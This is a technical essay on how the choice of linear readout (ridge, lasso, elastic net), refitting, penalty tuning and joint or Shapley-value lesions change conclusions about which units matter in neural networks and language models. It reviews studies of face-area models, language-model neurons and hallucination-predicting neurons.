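The regularised loss depends only on the sum of the weights, which is 1.95 at the minimum. Every way of dividing 1.95 between the units is equally good, so the split depends on details of the solver, such as which unit it updates first. If the solver gives the whole weight to unit 1, ablating unit 1 raises the error by about 4, while ablating its twin has no effect.

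| Readout | Weights | Cost of losing unit 1, readout fixed | Cost of losing unit 2, readout fixed | Cost of losing either, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.952 and 0.952 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.02 |
| Lasso, all weight on unit 1 | 1.95 and 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasso, even split | 0.975 and 0.975 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Elastic net, λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1 | 0.929 and 0.929 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.03 |

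With the readout fixed, the importance of unit 1 ranges from about 1 to 4 across the four readouts, and the importance of unit 2 ranges from 0 to 1.13, although the units are identical and all four readouts predict the target almost perfectly. Refitting the readout removes nearly all of this variation.

More copies widen the gap. With k copies and a ridge penalty close to zero, each copy gets a weight of 2/k, so removing one raises the error by (2/k)², which is 0.04 for ten copies and 0.0004 for a hundred. With a hundred copies, lesioning any one of them while keeping the readout fixed will have almost no effect, although the readout depends entirely on the group. Lasso could put all the weight on one of the hundred copies, and lesioning that copy would raise the error by about 4.

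### Coefficient size as an importance score

Many studies skip the lesion and rank units by the absolute size of their weights. For a penalised linear readout, we can work out what this ranking measures. In the least-squares derivation, the middle term vanished because the errors were uncorrelated with every unit. A penalty leaves some correlation. At the ridge minimum, the average product of the error and a unit's centred activity is λw, and at the lasso minimum it is λ/2 with the sign of w, for any unit whose weight is not zero. Mean ablation with the readout fixed therefore raises the training error by

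- w² × (variance + 2λ) under ridge
- w² × variance + λ|w| under lasso

For the identical units under ridge, this gives 0.952² × 1.2 = 1.09, as before. If all units have the same variance, ranking them by absolute weight gives the same order as lesioning each one in turn. So coefficient size is a good measure of how much this particular readout relies on each unit, but it is not a property of the layer.

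Suppose a layer holds ten copies of x and one unrelated unit z, both with variance 1, and the target is 2x + 0.5z. With a very weak ridge penalty, each copy gets a weight of 0.2 and z gets 0.5, so z ranks first. It is also the only unit whose loss would matter after refitting. But x accounts for 4 of the target's variance of 4.25, so an analyst who relied on this ranking would mistake x for the minor signal. A weak lasso penalty may instead put one copy first, z second and the other nine copies last with weights of zero, even though all ten copies are equally informative.

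Units that are similar but not identical show a milder version of this. Suppose two units have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the best weights without a penalty are 1.5 and 0.5. Ridge with λ = 0.1 changes the weights to 1.2 and 0.7. It shrinks their sum by 5 per cent but halves their difference, because the data constrain the difference much less. The increase in squared error from removing each unit with the readout fixed changes from 2.25 and 0.25 to 1.73 and 0.59. Lasso with the same λ subtracts about 0.026 from each weight, which leaves the difference at 1. If the difference arose by chance in a small sample, ridge reduces it but lasso doesn't, so a lasso ranking of similar units is more likely to change with the sample.

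Fitting the readout many times can show how stable the weights are. *Object recognition in primates*, a 2024 study, used this approach to simulate lesions in a model of early visual cortex. It trained a face classifier 100 times and grouped the model's filters by how consistently their weights kept the same sign. The sign stayed the same in at least 90 runs for 1,686 filters, and in all 100 for 406. However, a weight with a consistent sign is not necessarily large, and a lasso readout that switches between two copies of a unit will give each copy a weight of zero in many runs.

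### The scale of a unit's activity

A penalty on weights also makes the result depend on the units' scales. Multiplying a rectified unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 multiplies its output by 10. If we also divide its outgoing weights by 10, the next layer receives the same input as before, so the network's output doesn't change. Zero or mean ablation of the unit in the network also does the same damage as before.

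A regularised decoder fitted to that layer does change, because the rescaled unit now needs only a tenth of the weight to make the same contribution. Its ridge penalty is therefore a hundredth as large, and its lasso penalty a tenth. In the identical-units example with λ = 0.1, suppose the activity of unit 1 is multiplied by 10. Under ridge, unit 1 then contributes 1.98 of the 2 points needed and unit 2 contributes 0.02. With the readout fixed, removing unit 1 raises the error by 3.92 and removing unit 2 raises it by 0.0005, compared with 1.09 for either unit before the rescaling. Lasso puts all its weight on unit 1, which breaks the tie between the copies, but only because of a scale that makes no difference to the network.

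Ranking by raw weight makes this worse, because a unit with a large scale can have a small weight and still contribute a lot. The usual remedy is to standardise each unit before the fit by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), which uses ridge to predict brain responses from network features, computes these statistics from the training examples only, so that no information leaks from the test set. However, standardising gives a barely active unit, whose small fluctuations may be mostly noise, the same scale as the most active one.

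Analysts can also give the readout an input that doesn't depend on this scale. Cavus and colleagues score each neuron by its normalised contribution to its layer's output. That contribution is the neuron's activity multiplied by its outgoing weights, so multiplying one by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves it unchanged.

### Should the penalty be tuned again after a lesion?

Unlike least squares, a regularised readout has a penalty strength. When refitting the readout, the analyst can keep the strength chosen for the intact layer or choose it again for the remaining units.

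Refitting with the same λ after a lesion mixes the loss of information with a change in the penalty's effective strength. In the ridge example, the refitted readout lost 0.02 although the ablated unit was an exact copy of the survivor, so no information was lost. The loss comes entirely from the penalty, which is larger when one unit has all the weight that two used to share. Halving λ to 0.05 after the lesion gives the surviving unit a weight of 2/1.05, or 1.905. This equals the sum of the two original weights, so the predictions are identical to those of the intact readout and the 0.02 loss disappears. In general, k identical units with penalty λ behave like one unit with penalty λ/k. Removing redundant units therefore tends to make a fixed ridge penalty too strong.

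Choosing λ again after the lesion avoids this problem but adds noise. The analyst tries a range of strengths and keeps the one that does best on validation data, which must be separate from the data for the final measurement. Several strengths often do about equally well, so the chosen strength may differ before and after the lesion by chance. If a unit's unique contribution is small, the effect of this chance difference can be a large part of the measured effect.

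A worse mistake is to tune λ only after the lesion. If the intact readout keeps λ = 0.1, its error is 0.009. The lesioned readout, tuned on these noise-free data, would have no penalty and an error of zero. Removing the unit would then seem to improve performance, although the improvement came from the tuning. Both readouts should be tuned over the same range of penalty strengths, using the same validation examples and selection rule.

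The rule for choosing λ can itself go wrong. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* reports the correlation between predicted and actual responses but chooses λ by squared error, from 29 values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁸. Correlation ignores the scale of the predictions, which is mainly what λ sets. In the study's simulations, choosing by correlation often picked the lowest value on the list even where the signal was reliable, and choosing by squared error never did. To keep tuning separate from testing, the study splits the data into eight parts, holds out each in turn for testing, and tunes λ by five-fold cross-validation on the rest. A lesion study could repeat this procedure with and without the unit.

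Tuning λ again after each lesion is the better way to measure a unit's unique contribution, which depends on how well the remaining units can do. A readout with an unsuitable penalty doesn't show this. If tuning for thousands of lesions takes too much compute, the analyst can keep the λ chosen for the full set and tune again for only a sample of units, to see how much of the measured drop in performance is due to the penalty.

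### Two models of a face-selective brain area

Prince and colleagues showed that the choice of readout can change the result of a lesion even when it barely affects prediction. They used brain scans of one person looking at photographs to model the average response of the right fusiform face area, a patch of visual cortex that responds strongly to faces. They ran the same photographs through AlexNet, the image classifier in which Cho and colleagues studied number, and fitted two linear readouts to the 4,096 units of one late layer. One readout used ridge, and the other used lasso with only positive weights allowed.

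The two readouts predicted the area's responses to 1,000 validation images about equally well. Prince and colleagues then took the 1 per cent of units with the largest absolute weights in each readout, 41 units per readout, and set their outputs to zero in AlexNet without retraining. They measured how much AlexNet's accuracy fell for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Across categories, the drops in accuracy from the two lesions had a correlation of only 0.149. Several of the categories that lost the most accuracy after the lasso-based lesion, such as trombone and balance beam, had photographs containing faces, while those that lost the most after the ridge-based lesion, such as container ship and pole, did not.

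Prince and colleagues conclude that two models can predict a brain area equally well and still imply different things about what the area does. They favour sparse, positive weights because later layers of a rectified network receive only positive activity. We can't tell from the experiment whether sparsity or the restriction to positive weights made the difference. Ridge allowed negative weights, so ranking units by the absolute size of their weights would include units that are active when the face area is quiet, which could easily be units for ships. Testing a ridge readout with only positive weights, or a lasso that allows both signs, would separate the two explanations.

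The low correlation may also be partly noise. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per category, so one extra mistake changes a category's accuracy by 2 points, and losing 41 of 4,096 units may not change most categories' accuracy by much more than that. Repeating each lesion's measurement on two halves of the images would show how high the correlation could have been. Prince and colleagues scored their readouts by correlation, and their description suggests that they also used that score to choose λ, the strength of the ridge penalty. If so, λ may be poorly determined, and the top 41 units in a ridge ranking could change with it.

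### Ranking neurons in language models

Since at least 2018, researchers have used regularised readouts to look for the neurons in language models that handle nouns, tense, French or false statements. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) fitted elastic-net classifiers to the activity of translation and language models and ranked neurons by absolute weight. They tested the ranking by keeping only the top or bottom 10 per cent of neurons. In one test they set the other neurons to zero and reused the classifier, and in the other they trained a new classifier on the neurons they had kept.

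A classifier that predicted English parts of speech from all the neurons in a translation model was right 93.5 per cent of the time. The same classifier was right 69.8 per cent of the time with only the top 10 per cent of neurons, and 15.8 per cent with only the bottom 10 per cent. With a newly trained classifier, these figures rose to 89.1 and 80.6 per cent. Most of the original gap therefore came from the first classifier's weights, not from what the neurons encode. The remaining gap of 8.5 points is a better estimate of how much more information about parts of speech the top neurons encode. Giving every word its most common tag is right 91.6 per cent of the time, which is more than the top neurons achieved with either classifier.

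Dalvi and colleagues point out that the penalties directly control the ranking, but accuracy was little help in choosing them. They set λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00001, which gave 93.4 per cent accuracy on the tuning grid, compared with 94.0 per cent for no penalty. A wide range of weaker penalties would have been about as accurate and could have produced different rankings. The choice of penalties may also affect their finding that information about months is held in a couple of neurons while information about nouns is spread over several dozen. They counted the neurons that make up the first 25 per cent of the total weight, and that count depends on how strongly the readout favours sparse weights.

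Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, automated the choice. They scored each pair of penalties as

0.5 × (Aₜ − A_b) − 0.5 × (A_z − Aₗ)

Here Aₜ and A_b are the classifier's accuracy with only the top or only the bottom 20 per cent of neurons left, Aₗ is its accuracy with all neurons, and A_z is the accuracy of a classifier without a penalty. The first part of the formula rewards a large gap between Aₜ and A_b. The researchers then presented the same kind of gap as evidence that the ranking was correct. For parts of speech in the language model BERT, the top fifth of neurons gave 90.2 per cent accuracy and the bottom fifth 16.9. These figures come from new text, so the gap is not an accident of the tuning data, but a procedure that searches for readouts with a large gap will find one in many layers, including highly redundant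 ones.

Durrani and colleagues' retraining results are more informative. A new classifier trained on only 400 of BERT's 9,984 neurons reached 95.9 per cent accuracy, against 96.0 per cent with all of them. Labelling each word's grammatical role in the sentence is harder, and 1,500 neurons were enough for that. These sets of neurons are sufficient for their tasks, but a different 400 might have done as well.

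### Good probes and good rankings

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) first criticises such tests for mixing up the quality of a ranking with the quality of the classifier. Antverg and Belinkov paired several rankings with two kinds of classifier on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In about half of them, one classifier did better with a random ranking, or even with a ranking in reverse order, than the other did with its own best ranking. A high score for the top neurons may therefore be due more to a good classifier than to a good choice of neurons.

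Their second criticism is that the tests don't show what the language model itself uses. To find out, they changed the top neurons in a multilingual version of BERT and looked at the words it predicted. Zeroing had surprisingly little effect. In one early layer, they could usually set about 400 of the 768 neurons to zero without changing the output. Moving each neuron's activity towards its average for another value of the attribute, such as from masculine to feminine, worked better. In Spanish, doing this to 50 neurons changed the gender of the predicted word, and kept the word otherwise the same, in 37 per cent of cases, while zeroing the same neurons never did.

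The best ranking in these tests used no classifier. It scored each neuron by the difference between its average activity for one value of the attribute and for another. This avoids the problem of divided credit, because identical neurons always get identical scores, but the scores still depend on the neurons' scales. The test also favoured this ranking, a bias that Antverg and Belinkov do not discuss. The intervention shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, and this ranking picks the neurons with the largest differences, so it changes the model more than other rankings do with the same number of neurons. Making the intervention the same size for every ranking would give a fairer comparison.

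Fan and colleagues found that lasso and elastic net shared up to 64 per cent of their top neurons in BERT, while ridge shared at most 29 per cent with any other method. Yet new classifiers did best when trained on ridge's top neurons. With 30 neurons, accuracy on parts of speech was 95 per cent for ridge, 93 for lasso and 81 for random neurons. With 100 neurons, even random ones reached 92 per cent.

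Fan and colleagues distrust this kind of test for the same reasons as Antverg and Belinkov, and propose judging a method by how well its top neurons agree with those of other methods. Ridge scores poorly by this standard in BERT. But agreement is weak evidence of correctness when the methods share an assumption, and some of the agreement here comes from using the same penalty. The elastic net used the same lasso penalty of 0.01 as the lasso readout, plus a ridge penalty of 0.01. In Dalvi and colleagues' grid, a lasso penalty of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 46 points, while a ridge penalty of the same size lowered it by less than 3. If Fan and colleagues' models behaved similarly, the lasso penalty dominated the elastic net, and its ranking was bound to resemble that of the lasso readout.

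### Searching for the smallest set

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) directly limited their probes to at most k neurons, with k as low as 1. For larger k, they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, retrained on those and repeated this with fewer neurons each time. For small k, they could use an algorithm that provably finds the best set. But the best set may not be the only good one, and they warn that searching for the sparsest probe can miss important neurons that are redundant in the probing data. They suggest removing the neurons already found and searching again.

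Gurnee and colleagues followed up some of their probes by zeroing the selected neuron in the language model. Zeroing a neuron that was active almost only on French text raised the prediction loss on French by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2 per cent in a model with 6.9 billion. The larger model has more than 40 times as many neurons, and may well spread its information about French over more of them, as in the example with k copies. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this explanation for the French neurons, and a larger model could also rely less on any general signal that a text is French.

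A small set of units can do well because the information is spread across many units. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) used lasso to select neurons and then trained ridge probes on them to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The probes worked well with about ten neurons. But random sets of neurons also performed well above chance, and the selected neurons were clearly better mainly when the sets were very small. Without the random sets for comparison, the result with ten neurons would have looked like strong evidence for localisation.

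### Are there hallucination neurons?

Cavus and colleagues have made the most thorough check of a sparse selection so far. They studied "H-neurons", which Gao and colleagues had linked to hallucination, in which a language model states falsehoods as fact. They asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, each question ten times and kept the questions that it always or never got right. They then trained a lasso classifier to tell correct answers from false ones using the activity of the model's 348,160 neurons. It gave non-zero weights to nine neurons for trivia questions, eight for biomedical ones and four for a set of web searches. Given one false and one correct biomedical answer, the classifier would score the false one higher 97 per cent of the time.

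To find out whether these neurons were special, the researchers ran the three tests below, which are useful for any lasso selection. For trivia, they tested ten neurons from a repeat of the experiment instead of the original nine.

- They looked for neurons outside the selection that correlated with the selected ones. Of the 22 neurons tested, 19 had at least one such partner with a correlation above 0.7.
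- They repeated the selection on resampled training data. The overlap between two selections, as a share of all the neurons in either, averaged between 0.45 and 0.69.
- They replaced lasso with ridge and took the same number of top neurons. Only 10 per cent of the lasso neurons for trivia were among them, 25 per cent for biomedicine and none for web searches.

This is the expected result when lasso chooses among similar units, and Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons predict hallucination but are not its only location. The first test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a partner with a correlation of 0.7 predicts only about half of a neuron's variance. By the earlier formula, such a partner would reduce the effect of a lesion by about half after refitting. Many partners together might replace the neuron completely, but showing that would require removing the neuron and refitting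 the probe.

However, four neurons appeared in both the trivia and the biomedical selections, which would almost never happen if lasso picked neurons at random from the whole model. This overlap could also occur when lasso finds nothing of interest, because lasso favours inputs with a large scale, and the same neurons may have a large scale in both sets of data.

Cavus and colleagues also silenced the nine trivia neurons in the model itself. Its accuracy fell by 2.4 points, from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, a small but statistically significant drop. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it by 1.4 points, to 48.2 per cent. They read this as support for a causal role that the random neurons do not have, but their significance test compared the lesioned model with the intact one rather than with the random lesions.

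## How should redundant units be lesioned?

Removing one unit at a time can miss very important units, because other units may carry the same information. In the two-unit example, if both activities are replaced with their means, the readout outputs 4 on every input. The mean squared error then rises by 3.8, the variance of x₁ + x₂. Refitting doesn't help, because only the intercept is left to fit and 4 is already its best value.

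| Lesion (mean ablation) | Cost, readout fixed | Cost, readout refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 alone | 1 | 0.19 |
| Unit 2 alone | 1 | 0.19 |
| Sum of the single costs | 2 | 0.38 |
| Both units | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Joint cost minus the sum | 1.8 | 3.42 |

With the readout fixed, the single lesions account for about half of the pair's contribution. They account for a tenth when the readout is refitted, because each unit's measured contribution then includes only what the other can't predict.

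In a nonlinear network, lesioning either of two redundant units alone can leave accuracy unchanged, even when lesioning both lowers it. Suppose both units are 1 when a picture contains a face and 0 when it doesn't, and half of all pictures contain one. The network answers "face" when the two activities add up to more than 0.75, so it is always right. If we set one unit to zero or to its mean of 0.5, the sum still falls on the correct side of 0.75, and accuracy stays at 100 per cent. If we ablate both, the sum is the same for every picture, and accuracy drops to 50 per cent. By contrast, if a readout is fitted by least squares and its weights are then held fixed, removing any unit that varies and has a non-zero weight raises the error on the fitting data.

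### The interaction of two units

The interaction of two units is the drop in performance from removing both minus the sum of the drops from removing each alone. In the face example, it is 50 percentage points. A positive interaction means that each unit can at least partly compensate for the loss of the other. A negative one means that the second lesion does less damage after the first than it would alone.

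The sign of the interaction can depend on whether the experimenter refits the readout after each lesion. Raising the threshold in the face example from 0.75 to 1.75 makes the network answer "face" only if both units are active. Ablating either unit then lowers accuracy by 50 points, and ablating both lowers it by the same 50, so the interaction is −50 even though the units carry the same information as before. An interaction measured with a fixed readout therefore describes how the network combines the two units. To measure how much of the task information they share, the experimenter can refit the threshold after each lesion, which reduces the single-lesion drops to zero and returns the interaction to +50.

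For a linear least-squares readout with fixed weights, mean ablation gives an interaction of

2 × w₁ × w₂ × covariance of x₁ and x₂

This is 1.8 in the running example, because the two lesions usually cause errors of the same sign, which add up. If the target were x₁ − x₂ instead, the errors would mostly cancel and the interaction would be −1.8. It would still be negative after refitting. The two units together would explain all of the target's variance, which is 0.2, and each single lesion would reduce the explained variance by 0.19, so the interaction would be 0.2 − 0.38 = −0.18. Unit 1 would explain only 0.01 of the variance on its own, but would add 0.19 when unit 2 is present. A correlation of 0.9 between two units therefore does not prove that they are redundant for a given task.

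The replacement value matters even more for joint lesions than for single ones. In the running example, setting both units to zero raises the loss by 19.8, against 5 for each alone, which gives an interaction of 9.8. Of this, 8 arises because removing the two units' means shifts the output in the same direction, so zero ablation would show an interaction of 8 even if the units were uncorrelated. With resampling, the experimenter also has to decide whether to draw both replacements from the same input, which raises the loss by 7.6, or from two different inputs, which raises it by 5.8.

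### Which sets to remove

The number of possible joint lesions grows so fast that experimenters nearly always have to choose among them. The table gives the number of lesions for a layer of 20 units, such as the first layer of Meyes and colleagues' digit network.

| Design | Lesions for 20 units | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One unit at a time | 20 | Redundancy of any kind |
| Groups chosen in advance | One per group | Substitutes outside the group |
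| Cumulative ablation, one order | 20 | What happens in other orders |
| All pairs | 190 | Redundancy among three or more units |
| All subsets | 1,048,575 | Nothing within the layer |
| Shapley values from 1,000 random orders | Up to 20,000 | Which units interact with which |

Choosing groups in advance takes the least compute and works well when there is reason to expect the units to substitute for one another, for instance because they respond to the same thing. But if a group leaves out one good substitute, lesioning it can make it seem as unimportant as a single unit. This problem may also affect Luo and colleagues' lesions of one cell type at a time.

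One remedy is to lesion progressively larger groups of correlated units. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) describes a version of this procedure for the input variables of a statistical model. The analyst leaves out one variable and refits, then also leaves out the variable most correlated with it, and continues until none remain, plotting the increase in error at each step. In a simulation with three variables that correlated at 0.95, the increase in error understated the first variable's importance less as the group grew. In the running example, the increase in error goes from 0.19 to 3.8 in one step. The curve can fall if the readout is fixed, but not with refitting and unlimited data, because a smaller set of units can't support a better readout.

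Lesioning every pair of units can find units that substitute for each other without a prior guess about which ones do, but it misses redundancy among three units. If any one of the three is enough, removing one or two of them doesn't reduce performance, so every pairwise interaction is zero. The number of pairs also becomes a problem in large networks. Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, has about 148 million pairs of filters.

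### Cumulative ablation

In cumulative ablation, the experimenter removes more and more units and plots performance against the number removed. The shape of the curve depends on whether the experimenter refits the readout after each removal. Suppose k identical units contribute equally to predicting 2x, where x has variance 1. If the readout stays fixed, removing m of them raises the mean squared error by 4(m/k)², so removing half the units does a quarter of the total damage. If the readout is refitted, the error doesn't rise until the last unit is removed, when it rises by 4.

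The order of removal also matters. Many studies rank units by how much performance drops when each is lesioned alone, then remove them starting with the smallest drop, as in pruning. This method fails when units are redundant, because all the copies rank at the bottom and are removed early. Repeating the single lesions on the remaining units after each removal avoids this. In the face example with the lower threshold, once one unit has been removed, lesioning the other lowers performance by 50 points, so it moves to the top of the ranking. For 20 units, repeated ranking takes 210 lesions instead of 20.

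Units can be lesioned in random order without ranking them first, and Morcos and colleagues used this method to compare whole networks. They trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. Each was trained with true labels and, in separate versions, with various shares of the labels shuffled at random. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising them, so the researchers measured accuracy on the training images, where nearly all the networks started close to 100 per cent. They zeroed units in ten random orders, using all layers of the digit network and the last three layers of the others.

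Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner under ablation than those trained on true labels, although more shuffling did not always mean a steeper curve. Among 200 networks with the same design, trained on the same CIFAR-10 images with unshuffled labels, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Across 96 training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. These curves measure the robustness of a whole network, but they can't show whether it comes from many idle units or many copies of useful ones, since random removal spares performance in both cases.

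Morcos and colleagues' experiment with dropout separates copying from other kinds of robustness more clearly. Dropout silences a random share of units during training. The researchers expected it to protect a memorising network only against lesions up to about that share, because the network could copy each piece of information into a few other units, and training would produce only as many copies as that share required. They trained digit networks on true or shuffled labels, with dropout shares of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Ablating units up to the share used in training hardly affected training accuracy for either kind of label. Beyond that share, the networks with shuffled labels deteriorated much faster than those with true labels, which were about equally robust whatever the dropout share.

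A rough calculation shows why a few copies would give this pattern. If a network stores the same information in each of three units and we remove a random share p of all units, the information is lost with a probability of about p³, which is 0.1 per cent when p is 10 per cent and 22 per cent when p is 60 per cent. Removing only one unit always leaves at least two copies, so single-unit lesions would make all three units look unimportant.

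### All 64 subsets of six neurons

Testing every subset is practical for a small group. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this for six neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The neurons are in six different layers, and after the article "an" they raise the probability of words that begin with a vowel. The researchers found them by looking for neurons that repeatedly had a strong estimated influence on the same predictions.

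Zeroing all six neurons in the otherwise intact model changed its predictions considerably. On prompts that ended in "an", the median Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons had almost no effect. To study the neurons within the group, Shilov and colleagues then zeroed every other MLP neuron in those six layers, except four that are active on a large share of all text. They tested all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts.

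| Neurons of the group left intact | Mean divergence from the original prediction |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All but those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All but those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The effects of removing the six neurons one at a time add up to about 0.1 at most, while removing them all together has an effect of 4.5. The neuron in layer 14 restores most of the prediction by itself, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", with unequal votes. Testing all pairs would have found the substitution between layers 5 and 14 but missed most of the group's effect.

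Their choice of prompts guaranteed part of this gap. They used only prompts on which removing the group had a large effect and keeping it was enough to preserve the prediction, so the joint effect had to be substantial. The selection did not, however, require the effects of removing single neurons to be so small. They also measured these effects with nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers removed. In the intact model, those other neurons could help make up for a loss.

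Not all such groups are redundant. Another group in the same model has seven neurons that help to copy a word from earlier in the text, and removing one of them raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Shapley values

A layer with hundreds of units rules out testing every subset, and even complete results would be hard to read. The Shapley value reduces them to one number per unit. It comes from a 1953 paper by the economist Lloyd Shapley on how to divide the earnings of a group among its members. Let N be the set of all n units, and let v(S) be the system's performance when only the units in S are intact. The Shapley value of unit i is

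φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain unit i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The second bracket is what unit i adds to the units already present. The first is the probability that exactly those units come before unit i when all n stand in random order. So φᵢ is the average improvement from adding unit i, over all possible orders. Read backwards, it is the average damage from removing it.

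Two units can be removed in only two orders. In the running example with the readout fixed, removing unit 1 first raises the loss by 1, and removing it after unit 2 raises the loss by 3.8 − 1 = 2.8, for an average of 1.9. With refitting, the two increases are 0.19 and 3.8 − 0.19 = 3.61, which also average 1.9. The averages match because the units are alike and their values must add up to the total increase of 3.8, so each unit gets half.

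For two units, the Shapley value of each is the effect of lesioning that unit alone plus half of the interaction. This corrects the underestimate from single lesions, but it doesn't show how the units depend on each other. Two uncorrelated units could also have values of 1.9 each, with no redundancy between them. In the face example, each unit has a value of 25 points whether one active unit is enough or the network needs both.

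A linear readout doesn't require any sampling of orders. If it is a least-squares readout with fixed weights and the lesions are mean ablations, the only interactions are between pairs, and each unit receives half of each. The Shapley value is then

φᵢ = wᵢ × covariance of xᵢ and ŷ

which for unit 1 gives 1 × (1 + 0.9) = 1.9. The formula also corrects a ranking from the last section, where ten copies of x with weights of 0.2 came below an unrelated unit z with a weight of 0.5. Each copy has a Shapley value of 0.4, and z has 0.25. But the correction has a limit. With a hundred copies, each would have a value of 0.04 and z would be first again. Dividing credit equally among many copies makes each one look small, and only a lesion of the whole group shows what it supplies.

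### Estimating Shapley values by sampling

In nonlinear networks, Shapley values have to be estimated. The experimenter removes the units one by one in a random order and credits each unit with the drop in performance when it is removed. Repeating this with new random orders and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate. Morcos and colleagues also removed units cumulatively in random order, so experiments like theirs could yield these estimates from the same runs if the researchers recorded which unit they removed at each step.

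Redundancy makes the estimate noisier. In the running example, the drop for unit 1 is either 1 or 2.8 with the readout fixed, which gives a standard deviation of 0.9. With refitting, the drop is either 0.19 or 3.61, which gives a standard deviation of 1.71. After 100 random orders, the standard errors are 0.09 and 0.17, respectively, and halving them takes four times as many orders.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, made the method feasible for Inception-v3. They set filters to their mean outputs and left all weights fixed, since even light retraining for every subset would have taken far too much compute. They also used two shortcuts:

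- Once accuracy in a round fell below a threshold, they stopped and gave the remaining filters no credit in that round. This reduced the computation by almost a factor of ten.
- They kept upper and lower bounds on every filter's value and drew further samples only for filters whose bounds still straddled the 100th-largest value. In a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this cut the number of samples from around 100,000 per filter to below 10,000 for most, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the one from the slower method.

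A few filters in Inception-v3 had large Shapley values, and most had values near zero. Removing the top 10 lowered test accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 per cent, while removing 20 random filters had no effect. The ranking clearly picks out filters that matter together. But beating random filters is an easy test, which a ranking by single lesions might also pass. To justify the extra computation, removing the top filters in the Shapley ranking would have to lower accuracy more than removing the same number from the top of the single-lesion ranking. *Neuron Shapley*'s shortcuts are still in use. For example, *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) applies them to networks that learn one task after another.

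The sampling problem is harder for neurologists, because they can't choose which lesions their patients have. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, divided each half of the brain into eight regions, which gives 256 possible patterns of damage. They had fewer than 80 patients for each side, so they trained a model to predict the severity of symptoms for the patterns they had not seen. Their Shapley values depend partly on that model.

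### A game-playing network under single and joint lesions

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single lesions with joint lesions in a network that plays Space Invaders and has 19 neurons and 51 connections. They first removed each neuron and each connection individually. To estimate Shapley values, they then sampled 1,000 random orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, which produced about 70,000 different joint lesions.

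Silencing neuron 0 alone, which removes all 11 of its connections, hardly changed the score, but removing only the loop from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than removing any other single connection. Both neuron 0 and its loop ranked highest by Shapley value. The connection to neuron 0 from an input neuron labelled −4 had a large negative Shapley value, although removing it alone made almost no difference.

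Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". Input −4 excites it, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes so active that the network keeps choosing to do nothing, and the score collapses. Without the input from −4, neuron 0 stays quiet whether or not the loop is there. Removing the input therefore repairs the damage from removing the loop. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, and have seen it in cats whose vision partly recovered after a second brain lesion. Removing both lowers the score by much less than the sum of the drops from removing each alone, so the interaction, as defined here, is strongly negative. Fakhar and Hilgetag subtract the other way round and report a positive number, which they call net synergy. They also found a handful of strongly redundant pairs, though they based the pairwise analysis on only 100 orders.

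They conclude that single lesions gave a biased ranking and missed key elements. The pair of connections is good evidence for this, because recordings of the neurons' activity confirmed the mechanism. Neuron 0 is less clear evidence. Since silencing it alone does no harm, its high Shapley value must come from networks in which other neurons are already missing. The single lesion correctly shows that the intact network does not rely on neuron 0.

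### Objections to Shapley values

Verdinelli and Wasserman make a general form of this objection. Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms: the values add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal values, a member that never changes the outcome gets zero, and the values for a sum of two performance measures are the sums of the values for each measure. Ghorbani and Zou treat these as desirable properties for neurons. Verdinelli and Wasserman reply that Shapley designed the axioms for players in a cooperative game. Most subsets of a model's variables make bad predictions, and they see no reason why behaviour in bad models should affect a variable's importance, or why importances should add up when variables interact.

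A small example supports them, using the two units from the running example and a least-squares readout x₁ − 0.5x₂. Removing unit 2 with the other weights fixed raises the error by 0.25, so the readout relies on it. Yet its Shapley value, which also counts the case where unit 1 has already been removed, is −0.2. In that case the readout is left with −0.5x₂, which tends to fall when the target rises, so removing unit 2 reduces the error. The negative value therefore comes from a damaged readout that nobody uses. In large networks, more of the damage in heavily lesioned subsets may also be what Li and Janson call spoofing, which is harm caused by the replacement values themselves. Ghorbani and Zou's threshold limits the problem because it excludes removals made after the network has stopped working.

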